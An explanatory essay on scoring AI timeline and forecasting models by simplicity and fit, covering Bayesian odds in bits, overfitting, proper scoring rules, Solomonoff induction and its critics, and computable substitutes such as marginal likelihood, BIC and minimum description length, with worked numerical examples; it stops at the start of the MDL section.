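# Scoring forecasting and AI timeline models by simplicity and fit to the past

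## What it means to score a model by simplicity and fit

A forecasting model is a rule that assigns probabilities to outcomes. Scoring a model by simplicity and fit means adding two numbers. The first stands for how probable the model was before anyone looked at the data, and it is higher for simpler models. The second stands for how probable the model made the data that were then observed. The method comes from Bayesian statistics, where the usual word for a model is "hypothesis", and it works for any rule that yields probabilities, whether about tomorrow's rain or the future of artificial intelligence (AI).

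A timeline model gives probabilities for when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters often quote only the median, the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. The full model consists of the probabilities for all dates and whatever the rule that produces them implies about the past.

### Why the forecast event is hard to use

Published timeline models disagree by decades. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's has a median of 2052 and gives a 15% chance of arrival by 2036. In 2023, Tom Davidson started from Cotra's estimates of training requirements, allowed for rising research spending, and arrived at 2043. Newer models forecast narrower milestones. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts the full automation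 of coding, among other things, and puts it about three to five years later than the same group's previous model did. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a simpler model related to that one. Its median for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

Some of this spread comes from the choice of event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But the report also finds that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data and definitions.

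We can't yet check who was right because none of these events has happened, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Waiting is also a slow way to learn. Suppose a rival of Cotra's had given a 5% chance of arrival by 2036 where she gave 15%. If 2036 ends without such AI, the rival will have given that outcome 95% and Cotra 85%, so sixteen years of evidence will favour the rival by a factor of only 1.12.

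A model can be tested against the past now, by retrodiction, which means deriving from the model an outcome that is already known. This is also called postdiction, hindcasting or backtesting. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, has an appendix on the subject. The researchers measured the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Among systems from 2023 onwards, the horizon doubled every 172 days. That trend rested on few systems (only two from 2023), and the 2024 systems alone gave a doubling time of about three months. So the researchers wrote a set of very short tasks, which let them measure systems as old as GPT-2, and found a doubling time of 207 days over 2019–2025. Extended back six years, the 172-day trend gives a horizon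 for 2019 roughly a quarter as long as the 207-day trend does. Whether that is a bad miss depends on how much scatter the trend allowed for. A doubling time alone doesn't specify this, so a model also has to assign probabilities to the possible values.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior odds

The prior is the probability given to a model before the data under discussion are used. The likelihood is the probability the model gives to the data that were in fact observed. For two models A and B and data D, Bayes' rule combines them:

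P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, or how much more probable A is than B given the data. The right-hand side contains the prior odds and the likelihood ratio. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) describes the prior odds as a measure of how much our initial beliefs favoured one theory, and the likelihood ratio as a measure of how well each theory predicted the data.

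Neither factor is enough alone. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this with Marfan syndrome, a disorder that affects about one person in 15,000. One eye feature appears in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it. Finding this feature is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds that a person has the syndrome by ten, but those odds are still only about 1 to 1,500.

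Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is a factor of two in probability. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* uses the same unit for belief and for evidence, so that one can simply add them: in the medical example the prior odds are −13.9 bits, the eye feature contributes +3.3, and the posterior odds are −10.6. For a single model M the score is

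score(M) = log₂ P(M) + log₂ P(D | M)

and the difference between two models' scores is the logarithm of their posterior odds. The score of one model on its own means little, since it leaves out a term, the overall probability of the data, that is the same for every model and cancels in the subtraction.

Bits also measure the length of messages. MacKay matches a probability of 2⁻ᴸ to a message L bits long. A model with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰ therefore takes 10 bits to specify, so one can read the prior term as a penalty for complexity.

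### A worked example

Model A has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰ and gives the observed data a probability of 2⁻²⁴. Model B is more complicated, with a prior of 2⁻¹⁶, but it fits better and gives the same data 2⁻²⁰. (Likelihoods this small are normal. A fair coin gives any particular run of 24 tosses a probability of 2⁻²⁴.)

| | Log prior (bits) | Log likelihood (bits) | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −10 | −24 | −34 |
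| Model B | −16 | −20 | −36 |

A wins by 2 bits, or 4 to 1. B's extra complexity costs it 6 bits, and its better fit wins back only 4.

If A and B are the only two candidates, A's 2-bit lead gives it a probability of 80%, and B still has 20%. MacKay points out that an ideal Bayesian forecast adds up the predictions of all the models, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one model. If A gave some milestone a 10% chance by 2030 and B gave it 60%, the combined forecast would be 20%, and B would contribute 12 of those 20 percentage points.

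The result is also easy to overturn. Someone who thought B was only 3 bits more complex than A, instead of 6, would find B ahead by 1 bit on the same data. More data could also overturn it. If B gained its 4 bits over ten data points and kept gaining at that rate, the two models would be level after fifteen points, and B would lead by 2 bits after twenty. The penalty for complexity is fixed, while differences in fit accumulate, so the prior matters less as the data grows. With a record as short as the one METR had for 2023, the prior can decide the outcome.

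### Overfitting

The penalty for complexity guards against overfitting, which means matching random variation in past data so closely that predictions of new data get worse. For example, ten points on a graph might rise from left to right with some scatter. A straight line through the middle misses nearly all of them slightly. A wiggly curve with ten adjustable coefficients passes through all ten exactly, so it is perfect on fit alone. But if an eleventh point lands close to the line, it will be far from the curve, which was already falling steeply as it left the tenth point.

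If each coefficient takes 10 bits to write down, the curve's ten coefficients take 80 more bits than the line's two. If both models also assume ordinary bell-shaped scatter of the right size, going through every point shortens the curve's description of the data by only about 6 bits compared with the best line. The line therefore has the better total score by about 74 bits, even though fit alone would favor the curve. As MacKay notes, more complex models can always fit the data better, so choosing by best fit leads to models with too many parameters and poor predictions.

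MacKay gives a numerical example. The sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 fits the rule "add 4", which continues it with 15 and 19. A certain cubic formula also fits the sequence exactly, but continues it with −19.9 and 1043.8. Even if the two kinds of rule start with equal priors, MacKay gets odds of about forty million to one for the arithmetic progression. The cubic has adjustable fractions that could have produced many other sequences, so its marginal likelihood, which is the probability it gives the observed sequence averaged over all settings of those fractions, is tiny. The exact odds depend on the range of values MacKay allowed for the fractions, but they favor the arithmetic progression regardless, because a flexible model spreads its probability over many possible sequences. This puts it at a disadvantage even when the prior contains no penalty for complexity.

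### How this differs from scoring resolved forecasts

Forecasting platforms also score probabilities, and those scores can be confused with scores for simplicity and fit. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as a rule that assigns a number based on the forecast and on the event or value that occurs. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Two proper rules are widely used. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score.

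When a forecaster gives probability q to a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. A forecaster who said 80% and saw the event happen gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a logarithmic score of 0.32 bits. The two scores differ sharply when a forecaster is confident and wrong. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, and the logarithmic score is 6.6 bits. If the forecast was 0%, the logarithmic score is infinite.

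Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, observe that the logarithmic score "is just negative log likelihood". The fit term in a Bayesian score is therefore the logarithmic score on past data, with the sign reversed. Suppose a model forecasts each data point in time order from the ones before it. If it gives three successive outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its logarithmic scores are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which add up to 6, and the likelihood of the whole sequence is 2⁻⁶. Gneiting and Raftery trace the connection to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1952 pointed out that the difference between two models' logarithmic scores is the log of the Bayes factor (the ratio of their marginal likelihoods). Good called this difference the weight of evidence.

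The Brier score can also be computed on past data, but unlike the logarithmic score, it can't be combined with a prior to give posterior odds. The same is true of the non-logarithmic proper scoring rules that Dawid and Musio consider for comparing models. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (2019) proves that, among rules that score successive predictions, only the logarithmic one is coherent with Bayesian updating. The proof assumes that the order of the data carries no information. That assumption is false for a rising trend, but logarithmic scores can be added up whether or not it holds.

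The arithmetic is the same, but scoring a timeline model differs from scoring a Metaculus forecaster in two ways. First, Metaculus does not consider how complicated a forecaster's reasoning was, so its score has no prior term. Second, its forecasters commit to their predictions before the outcome is known, whereas someone who builds a timeline model in 2026 has already seen how AI progressed up to 2025. When Gneiting and Raftery first equate the Bayes factor with a difference in logarithmic scores, they assume that the forecasting rule was completely specified before anyone observed the data.

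### Three questions for timeline models

In 2022, a participant in the online debate about AI timelines proposed judging timeline models with a prior that penalises complexity and a likelihood that measures how well each model fits the historical record. Anyone who uses this method has to answer three questions.

The 6-bit difference in simplicity between models A and B was an assumption, and halving it changed which model won. In theory, the ideal measure of simplicity is the Solomonoff prior, which halves a model's probability for each extra bit of program length.

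A model's close fit to known outcomes can be weak evidence for the model, because people who know the outcomes can adjust it until its likelihood looks excellent. For example, a wiggly curve can have an excellent likelihood because it overfits the data.

Many views about AI timelines are verbal arguments that state no probabilities, so the likelihood term in their score cannot be computed. For example, Sarma and colleagues consider perhaps the central disagreement in the field to be whether present methods, given more computing power and data, will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence. A person can hold either position firmly without having said how probable it made any particular result of the past ten years.

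## Solomonoff's theory and complexity as program length

In the worked example, model B was 6 bits more complex than model A, but that number was made up. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed calculating such numbers by writing each model as a computer program and counting the program's bits. His proposal grew into Solomonoff induction, a theory that covers every model a computer could run. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" for prediction that real methods could approach but not reach.

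### Models as programs

A Turing machine is a mathematical description of a computer that carries out one fixed procedure. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of that machine followed by its input. A programming language such as Python can do the same, given unlimited memory.

The theory treats all data as a string of bits that arrives one bit at a time. One can encode a table of measurements, such as the time horizons of successive AI systems, in this form. A model m gives each finite string x a probability m(x) that the data begin with x. The fair-coin model gives every string of t bits the probability 2⁻ᵗ. A model can also be deterministic, like the one that gives probability 1 to the binary digits of π and 0 to everything else. A model is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision.

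The Kolmogorov complexity K(m) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes m on a chosen universal computer U. Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently of Solomonoff. It applies to strings as well as models. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a two-line program can print it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

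Solomonoff's prior gives each model the weight 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵐ⁾. The weights add up to at most 1 if each program marks its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. A long series of coin tosses can then start with at most one program. It starts with a given program of L bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

The weighted sum over all computable models is the Solomonoff mixture:

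S(x) = Σₘ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵐ⁾ m(x)

To predict the next bit after seeing x, one divides the probability of the longer string by the probability of the string so far:

S(1 | x) = S(x1) / S(x)

This is the same as updating each model's weight by Bayes' rule and averaging the models' predictions with the new weights. After the data x, model m has weight 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵐ⁾ m(x) / S(x). The base-2 logarithm of the numerator is −K(m) + log₂ m(x), the score from the previous section with K(m) as the complexity penalty.

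Suppose the data so far are ten zeros and there are only three models. "Always 0" takes 8 bits, a fair coin takes 6, and "ten zeros, then ones forever" takes 20. The coin starts with the largest weight, 2⁻⁶, but it gave the ten zeros a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, so its weight falls to 2⁻¹⁶. The other two models gave the zeros a probability of 1, so their weights stay at 2⁻⁸ and 2⁻²⁰. "Always 0" then has 99.6% of the total weight, and the mixture gives a 1 on the next bit a probability of 0.2%. "Always 0" and "ten zeros, then ones forever" fit the data equally well, so the odds of 4,096 to 1 between them come entirely from the prior.

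A technical obstacle to summing over all computable models is that no program can list them all without also listing some faulty ones. There is no general way to tell whether a program will keep producing probabilities or get stuck. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, dealt with this around 1970 by enlarging the class to include rules that a program can only approximate from below, and by letting their probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The shortfall corresponds to the chance that the program stops producing output. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards the enlargement primarily as a formal device. It works because a mixture over the enlarged class belongs to that class, whereas a mixture over the computable models is not computable.

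### The convergence theorem

Let μ be the rule that actually generates the data, and suppose that μ is computable. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the mixture's predictions converge on those of μ, and that the total error along the way is limited. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give a version of the bound that amounts to

Σₜ E[(S(1 | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(1 | x₁…xₜ₋₁))²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + c

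Here x₁…xₜ₋₁ are the bits seen before step t, E is the average over the data that μ might produce, ln 2 is about 0.69, and c is a constant that does not depend on μ. The sum covers infinitely many predictions but is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

The proof starts from a property that Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls dominance. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them: S(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵐ⁾ m(x). Taking logarithms gives

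−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) + K(m)

The left-hand side is the mixture's total logarithmic score on the data, so that score can never be more than K(m) bits worse than the score of any model m, however long the data go on. This also holds when m is the true rule μ. The mixture's total excess over μ is the sum of its excesses at each step, and the expected excess at a step, measured in natural logarithms, is at least as large as the squared error there (the factor ln 2 comes from converting bits to natural logarithms). The mixture's total expected squared error therefore stays below a fixed limit, however many predictions it makes.

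The theorem assumes that the true rule is computable. It covers data with a trend, because the observations needn't be independent and the process can change over time. The inequality for logarithmic scores holds even if the true rule isn't computable, because it only compares the mixture with other models and is true for any string.

Neither result helps much with short records. If the true rule takes 100 bits, the limit on total squared error is about 69. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to that total, so the formula allows thousands of errors of that size. A forecaster with a few dozen measurements of AI systems gets no useful guarantee, even though each measurement contains several bits.

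### Sampling programs at random

One can reach nearly the same predictor without mentioning K. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introductory guide, defines it by feeding fair coin tosses to a universal computer that reads its input from left to right and never erases its output. *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the probability that the output starts with x as

R(x) = Σₚ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾

where p runs over the programs that make the output start with x, and l(p) is the length of p. The sum counts only minimal programs, meaning that it leaves out any program whose earlier bits were already enough to produce x.

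Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* builds the theory on this definition. The first tosses spell out a model's code, and the later tosses supply any randomness the model needs. R is therefore exactly a mixture of models, each weighted by the probability that random input begins with code for it. Short code is more likely to occur by chance, so simpler models get more weight without anyone having to assign the weights 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵐ⁾ by hand.

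The two sets of weights can differ. K depends only on a model's shortest program, while random sampling counts all of them, so under sampling 1,024 programs of 30 bits add as much weight as one program of 20 bits. Lang suggests that a model might have many programs because it leaves many arbitrary choices open, such as the choice of coordinate system in physics. The two mixtures give data the same probabilities up to a constant factor. However, probably no program can approximate the sampled weights from below, and a change of computer can alter them by more than any constant factor. Lang concludes that sampling is the more natural starting point but that weights based on K are likely the better basis for further theory.

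### Why favor short programs?

Choosing programs by coin toss suggests a counting argument for favoring short ones. Of the 2³⁰ possible results of 30 coin tosses, about a million begin with a given 10-bit program, and only one matches a given 30-bit program. If we knew only that a random program had generated the data, we should favor the 10-bit program by about a million to one.

The arithmetic is right, but it replaces an assumption about models with one about code. There is no evidence that tosses of a fair coin produced the world's program, and Lang treats the idea as a useful model, not a literal claim. The coin needn't be fair either. If it lands heads 90% of the time, a program of twenty heads has a probability of 12%, while a program of five tails has a probability of one in 100,000, so the longer program is far more probable. Yet Sterkenburg shows that universal machines fed by a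 biased coin like this give the same class of predictors as those fed by a fair one.

The convergence theorem, which people also cite in favor of simplicity, holds for any positive weights w(m) that add up to at most 1. The same proof works with w(m) in place of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵐ⁾, and the error budget becomes ln(1/w(μ)). Someone who swapped the weights of a 10-bit model and a 1,000-bit model would still converge on the truth whichever of the two was true. The simplicity prior does give a smaller error budget when the truth is simple, about 7 for a 10-bit rule compared with 693 for a 1,000-bit one. This is an advantage only if the truth is likely to be simple, which the argument was supposed to establish.

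Lang mentions a better result. For any rival set of weights that a program can approximate from below, a single constant factor limits how far any model's Solomonoff weight can fall below its rival weight. So Solomonoff's prior can't do much worse than any such rival in the long run. In the short run, how much worse it can do depends on the constant, which can be huge.

A third argument doesn't depend on random programs or convergence. There are infinitely many computable models, but if their weights add up to at most 1, only finitely many can have a weight above any given threshold. For example, at most 1,000 models can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. Since there are only finitely many programs of any given length, the weights must approach zero as the programs get longer. So anyone who gives every computable model a positive weight has to penalise complexity eventually.

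I think most people who accept the rules of probability should accept this argument, but it applies only to the far end of the list of models. A prior can give model B a million times the weight of model A and still decline as required among models of 10,000 bits. The argument would also work for any other numbering of the models, including one unrelated to simplicity.

The total weight must be finite, which limits how slowly the weight can fall as complexity rises. The number of models with complexity n grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ, so if the weight fell by a constant factor smaller than 2 for each bit, the total would be infinite. The weight could fall faster, though. *Algorithmic Information Theory* notes that any decreasing function of K would fit the idea of preferring simple strings and offers 2⁻ᴷ as one example. If the weight fell by a factor of 4 per bit, B's penalty relative to A would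 rise from 6 bits to 12.

### The choice of computer

Every value of K depends on the computer U. The standard defence is the invariance theorem. Suppose V is another universal computer, and that an interpreter for U written in V's language takes c bits. Any program for U then runs on V if one puts the interpreter in front of it, so for every object x

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

The same holds in the other direction, with a constant for the interpreter that runs V's programs on U. Neither constant depends on x. For a string of a billion bits, a constant of 100 bits hardly matters.

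It can matter a great deal for two timeline models. Take models A and B from the worked example, with 10 and 16 bits on U, and likelihoods of 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁰. Suppose that the interpreter for U takes 100 bits on V, that V has no shorter way to write A, and that V's language includes the main ingredients of B as basic instructions.

| | K on U (bits) | Score on U (bits) | K on V (bits) | Score on V (bits) |
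|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | −34 | 110 | −134 |
| Model B | 16 | −36 | 16 | −36 |

On U, A is simpler by 6 bits and scores better overall by 2 bits. On V, B is simpler by 94 bits and scores better overall by 98 bits. The invariance theorem allows both results. The 100-bit difference between them is modest, equal to about a dozen characters of text at eight bits per character.

Enough data could make up for this difference. Suppose a third computer made B 100 bits longer instead, so that A was 106 bits simpler. If B gained 4 bits of fit for every ten data points, as in the earlier example, it would need 265 data points to catch up with A. Sterkenburg adds that for any particular sequence, the difference in complexity between two computers "can be literally anything" if one can choose the computers afterwards.

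The problem is worst when two models agree on the past and disagree only about the future. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) connects it with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if no one has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language. For example, on some universal computers a string of zeros followed by ones has a shorter program than a string of zeros alone. Similarly, a timeline model in which the present trend continues and one in which it breaks next year have identical likelihoods, so their relative probability depends entirely on the prior.

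One reply is that some computers are more natural than others. Few people would choose a language with a special instruction for "ten zeros, then ones". Solomonoff himself looked for an objective choice. According to *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016), he eventually gave up and came to see the choice of computer as a subjective part of the prior, which one can use to include what one already knows. This is a reasonable position, but it means that not everyone has to accept the prior.

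The other reply is that the predictions of Solomonoff priors based on different computers almost surely converge as data accumulate. This follows from a general theorem about Bayesian updating, because the priors give positive probability to the same events. "Almost surely" allows exceptions with probability zero, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which they never agree. More importantly for forecasting, convergence in the limit does not show which predictions to trust after 30 data points.

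### Uncomputability and Neth's dilemma

No algorithm calculates K for every input. To show that a 500-bit program is the shortest for some string, we'd have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running when we check, and in general we can't know whether they will run forever or eventually print the string. The length of any program that prints the string is an upper bound on K, but we can't tell from two upper bounds which model is simpler. If the shortest known programs for A and B have 10 and 16 bits, the true values could still be 9 and 8.

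The mixture is uncomputable too, as is any predictor that can learn every computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the key argument in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor loses at least 1 bit at every step, even though the program that generates the sequence predicts it perfectly. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

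Defenders reply that one can approximate the ideal, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time and using the shortest one found. The estimates of K improve with more time and are exact in the limit. Predictions are harder to approximate than complexities, because a prediction is a ratio of two approximated quantities. Sterkenburg explains that an algorithm can approach the correct prediction in the limit, but more computation may temporarily make the estimate worse, and there is no general way to know how close the estimate is.

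Neth argues that approximation undermines the appeal to convergence. Convergence depends on the priors giving positive probability to the same events. By Putnam's argument, a computable approximation p must give probability zero to some computable sequence D. Another approximation q must also give probability zero to some computable sequence, but it may well give D a positive probability. The theorem then no longer guarantees that their predictions will converge. Neth also cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if p gives positive probability to an event to which q gives probability zero, then p must also give positive probability to their predictions differing maximally even after unlimited shared evidence.

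Defenders of the theory therefore have to choose between the exact prior, which convergence requires but nobody can use, and computable approximations, with which the influence of the computer may never disappear.

One possible solution is to accept only approximations that agree on which sequences are impossible. Neth answers that this rules out some computable patterns in advance, which the theory was meant to avoid. Another possible solution is to say that one's real prior is Solomonoff's and the approximation is just a tool for calculating with it. Neth doubts that a physical being can have a prior that it can neither represent nor act on.

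The dilemma seems to be a sound objection to the claim that the theory supplies a universal prior for practical use. It matters less for timeline models, because the promise of eventual agreement was already of little use to them. Even two exact Solomonoff priors can give wildly different forecasts of AI in 2030 after being updated on every measurement available today.

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

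Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Some writers have taken Solomonoff's theory as a proof of it. As Sterkenburg reconstructs their argument, Solomonoff's predictors favor simplicity and are reliable in essentially every case, so favoring simplicity leads to the truth.

Sterkenburg objects that the premises are about the same thing. He uses a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter about the predictors one gets by feeding coin tosses to universal computers. Taken over all choices of computer, these are exactly the predictors one gets by mixing all "effective" models (those that a program can at least approximate from below) with any effective set of positive weights. So the predictors all assume that an effective rule generates the data. "Essentially every case" in the second premise also means every case in which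 an effective rule generates the data. The argument therefore shows that predictors which assume an effective rule do well when there is one. Bayesian mixtures in general learn whatever they gave positive weight to.

The order of the weights still matters, since it determines how quickly the predictor learns. But the choice of computer determines the order, and one can make any finite sequence as simple as one likes by choosing a suitable computer.

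In the 2016 paper, Sterkenburg saw more promise in a different reading, in which the world need not be computable but the methods we can use must be. Solomonoff's predictor would then do about as well as any method we can use. In 2026 he argues that this reading fails too, because we can't use the predictor itself. He also rejects the weaker advice to approximate it. For any computable method, there is a universal computer and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, so the advice excludes nothing. He thinks it is more useful to ask what a method assumes and where those assumptions are likely to hold.

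Hutter is much more optimistic and describes Solomonoff's choice of models and prior as rigorous, "essentially unique" and universal. The word "essentially" allows for the constants, and the disagreement is partly about how much they matter. They may be harmless when the data string is very long. Similarly, Lang guesses that we should put more trust in the priors that evolution gave us when the record is short, and that approximating Solomonoff's prior becomes more useful as the record grows.

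Timeline models have short records, so Sterkenburg seems to me to have the better case on this point. A forecaster who penalizes model B by 6 extra bits needs to name the language in which B takes 6 more bits to describe and explain why that language suits the subject. Penalties for complexity can still be useful. MacKay calculated the odds in favor of "add 4" over the cubic without a universal computer, and minimum description length, a practical method inspired by Solomonoff's theory, doesn't require one either.

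### Should run time count?

K measures only the length of a program, so a program that runs for a billion years counts as no more complex than an equally short one that finishes in a second. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objects that Solomonoff's mixture therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His speed prior gives such data a low probability. In a popular account for Serious Science, he presents it as a way to turn limits on computing resources into prior probabilities. If the universe is the output of a program, and whatever runs the program has limited resources, we should expect outputs that take little computation.

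A penalty for run time also makes the prior computable, at least in principle. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) proved that a variant of the speed prior can predict data generated by rules whose probabilities are computable in a reasonable (polynomial) time. But calculating the prior takes doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a number that already has 309 digits when n is 10.

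It is doubtful that slow programs deserve a lower prior. The known ways of simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers become exponentially slower as the systems grow, and hardly anyone counts this as evidence against quantum mechanics. Schmidhuber's argument depends on a claim we can't check about what computes the universe.

For timeline models, a penalty on run time would mostly measure the wrong thing. Suppose the penalty adds one bit for each doubling of run time. A simulation that draws a million random scenarios would then get a penalty about 20 bits larger than one that draws a single scenario, which is more than three times the 6 bits that separated A from B. Yet the number of draws affects only the precision of the answer. It seems better to leave run time out of the score and treat it as a practical limit on which models anyone can test.

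## Scores that can be computed

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so scoring real models requires a substitute. Statisticians have several, and each gives a flexible model less credit than its best fit alone would suggest. They differ in the size of this reduction and in what the score estimates.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a coin lands heads 14 times in 20 tosses. The first model is a fair coin, which gives 14 heads a probability of 0.037. The second is a coin with a fixed but unknown chance θ of heads. If we set θ after seeing the result, the best choice is 0.7, which gives 14 heads a probability of 0.192. On fit alone, the second model is better by a factor of 5.2, or 2.4 bits.

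### Marginal likelihood and the Occam factor

The marginal likelihood removes the benefit of setting θ afterwards. It averages the likelihood over all values of θ, weighted by a prior:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ

With a uniform prior, every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the tosses. All 21 possible numbers of heads are then equally probable, so the integral is 1/21, or 0.048. The Bayes factor in favour of the adjustable coin is 0.048/0.037, or about 1.3. Averaging over θ reduced the adjustable coin's advantage from 2.4 bits to 0.4. If the two models were equally probable before the tosses, the adjustable coin now has a probability of 56% and the other model 44%.

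MacKay, who calls the marginal likelihood the "evidence", splits it into two factors:

evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

For one parameter with a uniform prior, the Occam factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. We can think of the model as a set of distinguishable submodels and the data as ruling out all but one. The Occam factor is then 1 divided by the number of submodels. For the coin it is 0.25, so the model is like a set of about four distinguishable coins.

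This formula comes from Laplace's method, which replaces the peak of the integrand with a bell curve of the same height and curvature. For the coin, the bell curve has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or 0.10, and an effective width of √(2π) times that, or 0.26. The estimated evidence is 0.049, close to the exact 0.048. The method fails when the peak isn't shaped like a bell. If all 20 tosses had been heads, the best θ would be 1 and the formula would give a width of zero, so the estimated evidence would also be zero, while the exact value would still be 1/21.

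### How the prior on a parameter changes the answer

The Bayes factor of 1.3 depends on the uniform prior. A uniform prior over a different range of θ gives a different Bayes factor for the same 20 tosses.

| Range allowed for θ | Marginal likelihood | Bayes factor against the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.048 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.092 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.165 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.047 | 1.3 |
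| 0 to 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

A narrow prior can raise or lower the score, depending on how well the values of θ it covers fit the data. If someone expected a bias towards tails, the data favour the fair coin over their hypothesis by ten to one. Someone who had good reason beforehand to expect a θ between 0.6 and 0.8 can legitimately claim the factor of 4.5. But someone who chose that range after seeing 14 heads has reintroduced overfitting through the prior.

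A chance must lie between 0 and 1, but many parameters have no natural limits, so their priors can be extremely wide. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1 and whose prior is a bell curve with a scale of 10. Raising the scale to 100 or 1,000 hardly affects the estimate, because the prior was already nearly flat in that region, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100, respectively. A factor of 100 is 6.6 bits, which is more than the complexity gap between models A and B in the first section's example.

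In the limit, the prior is uniform over all numbers and no longer adds up to 1, so the marginal likelihood is undefined. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes a way around this, which is to use the first few observations to turn the flat prior into a proper distribution and score the models only on the rest. This works well with a long record, but with ten data points it can use up much of the evidence.

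### The Bayesian information criterion

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the marginal likelihood without a stated prior. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, proposed choosing the model with the largest value of

log L̂ − ½ k log n

where L̂ is the best-fit likelihood, k the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of observations. Software usually reports this multiplied by −2, so that lower is better.

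The penalty comes from the Occam factor. As observations accumulate, the width of the likelihood peak shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for each parameter. With k parameters, the Occam factor therefore shrinks in proportion to n to the power −k/2, which contributes −½ k log n to its logarithm. Everything else, including the prior, stays bounded as n grows, and Schwarz drops it because the other terms eventually become much larger.

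For the coin, BIC's penalty is ½ log₂ 20, or 2.16 bits, which leaves the adjustable coin ahead by 0.21 bits. The exact lead under the uniform prior is 0.37 bits. The two figures are close largely because the uniform prior happens to suit the formula. Under the prior from 0.6 to 0.8, the exact penalty from averaging is only 0.22 bits, while BIC's is still 2.16. With few observations, the part Schwarz drops can be larger than the part he keeps.

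Schwarz's proof also assumes independent observations. Suppose someone mistakenly enters the 20 tosses twice. The best-fit advantage doubles to 4.75 bits but the penalty rises only to 2.66, so the adjustable coin's lead grows from 0.21 bits to 2.09 without any new information. Measurements of several closely related AI systems could exaggerate the evidence for a trend in the same way.

### Minimum description length

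Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, started from a different observation. The number of digits needed to write down a series of data depends on the model one assumes, so one can choose the model that makes the description shortest. In the original version, the description has two parts:

L(D) = L(H) + L(D | H)

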